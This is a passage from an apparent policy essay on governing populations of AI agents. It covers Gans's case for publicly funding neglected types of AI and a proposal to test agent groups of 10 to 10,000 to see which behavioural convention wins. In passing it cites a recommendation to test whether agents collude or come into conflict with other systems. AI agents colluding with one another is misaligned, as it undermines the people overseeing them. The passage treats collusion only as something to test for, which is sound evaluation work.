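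Variety keeps alternatives available. Gans recommends public funding for neglected types of AI for this reason, citing nuclear power, where military priorities influenced early reactor designs at the expense of safety and efficiency. But a population of agents with different leanings may start closer to the point where chance decides which convention wins, and changing that convention later would require several developers to cooperate. A government might reasonably support variety in research and in the models on sale without requiring every marketplace to contain a mixture of agents.

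Tests at several population sizes are probably the cheapest measure on the list. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* recommends testing how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or come into conflict. A useful test would run groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, some evenly split between conventions at the start and some with 90% already following one. If the larger groups always reach the same outcome from both starts, the developer should change the model, and there is little reason to hurry. If they stay as they started, officials need to know the default setting before the agents go on sale.
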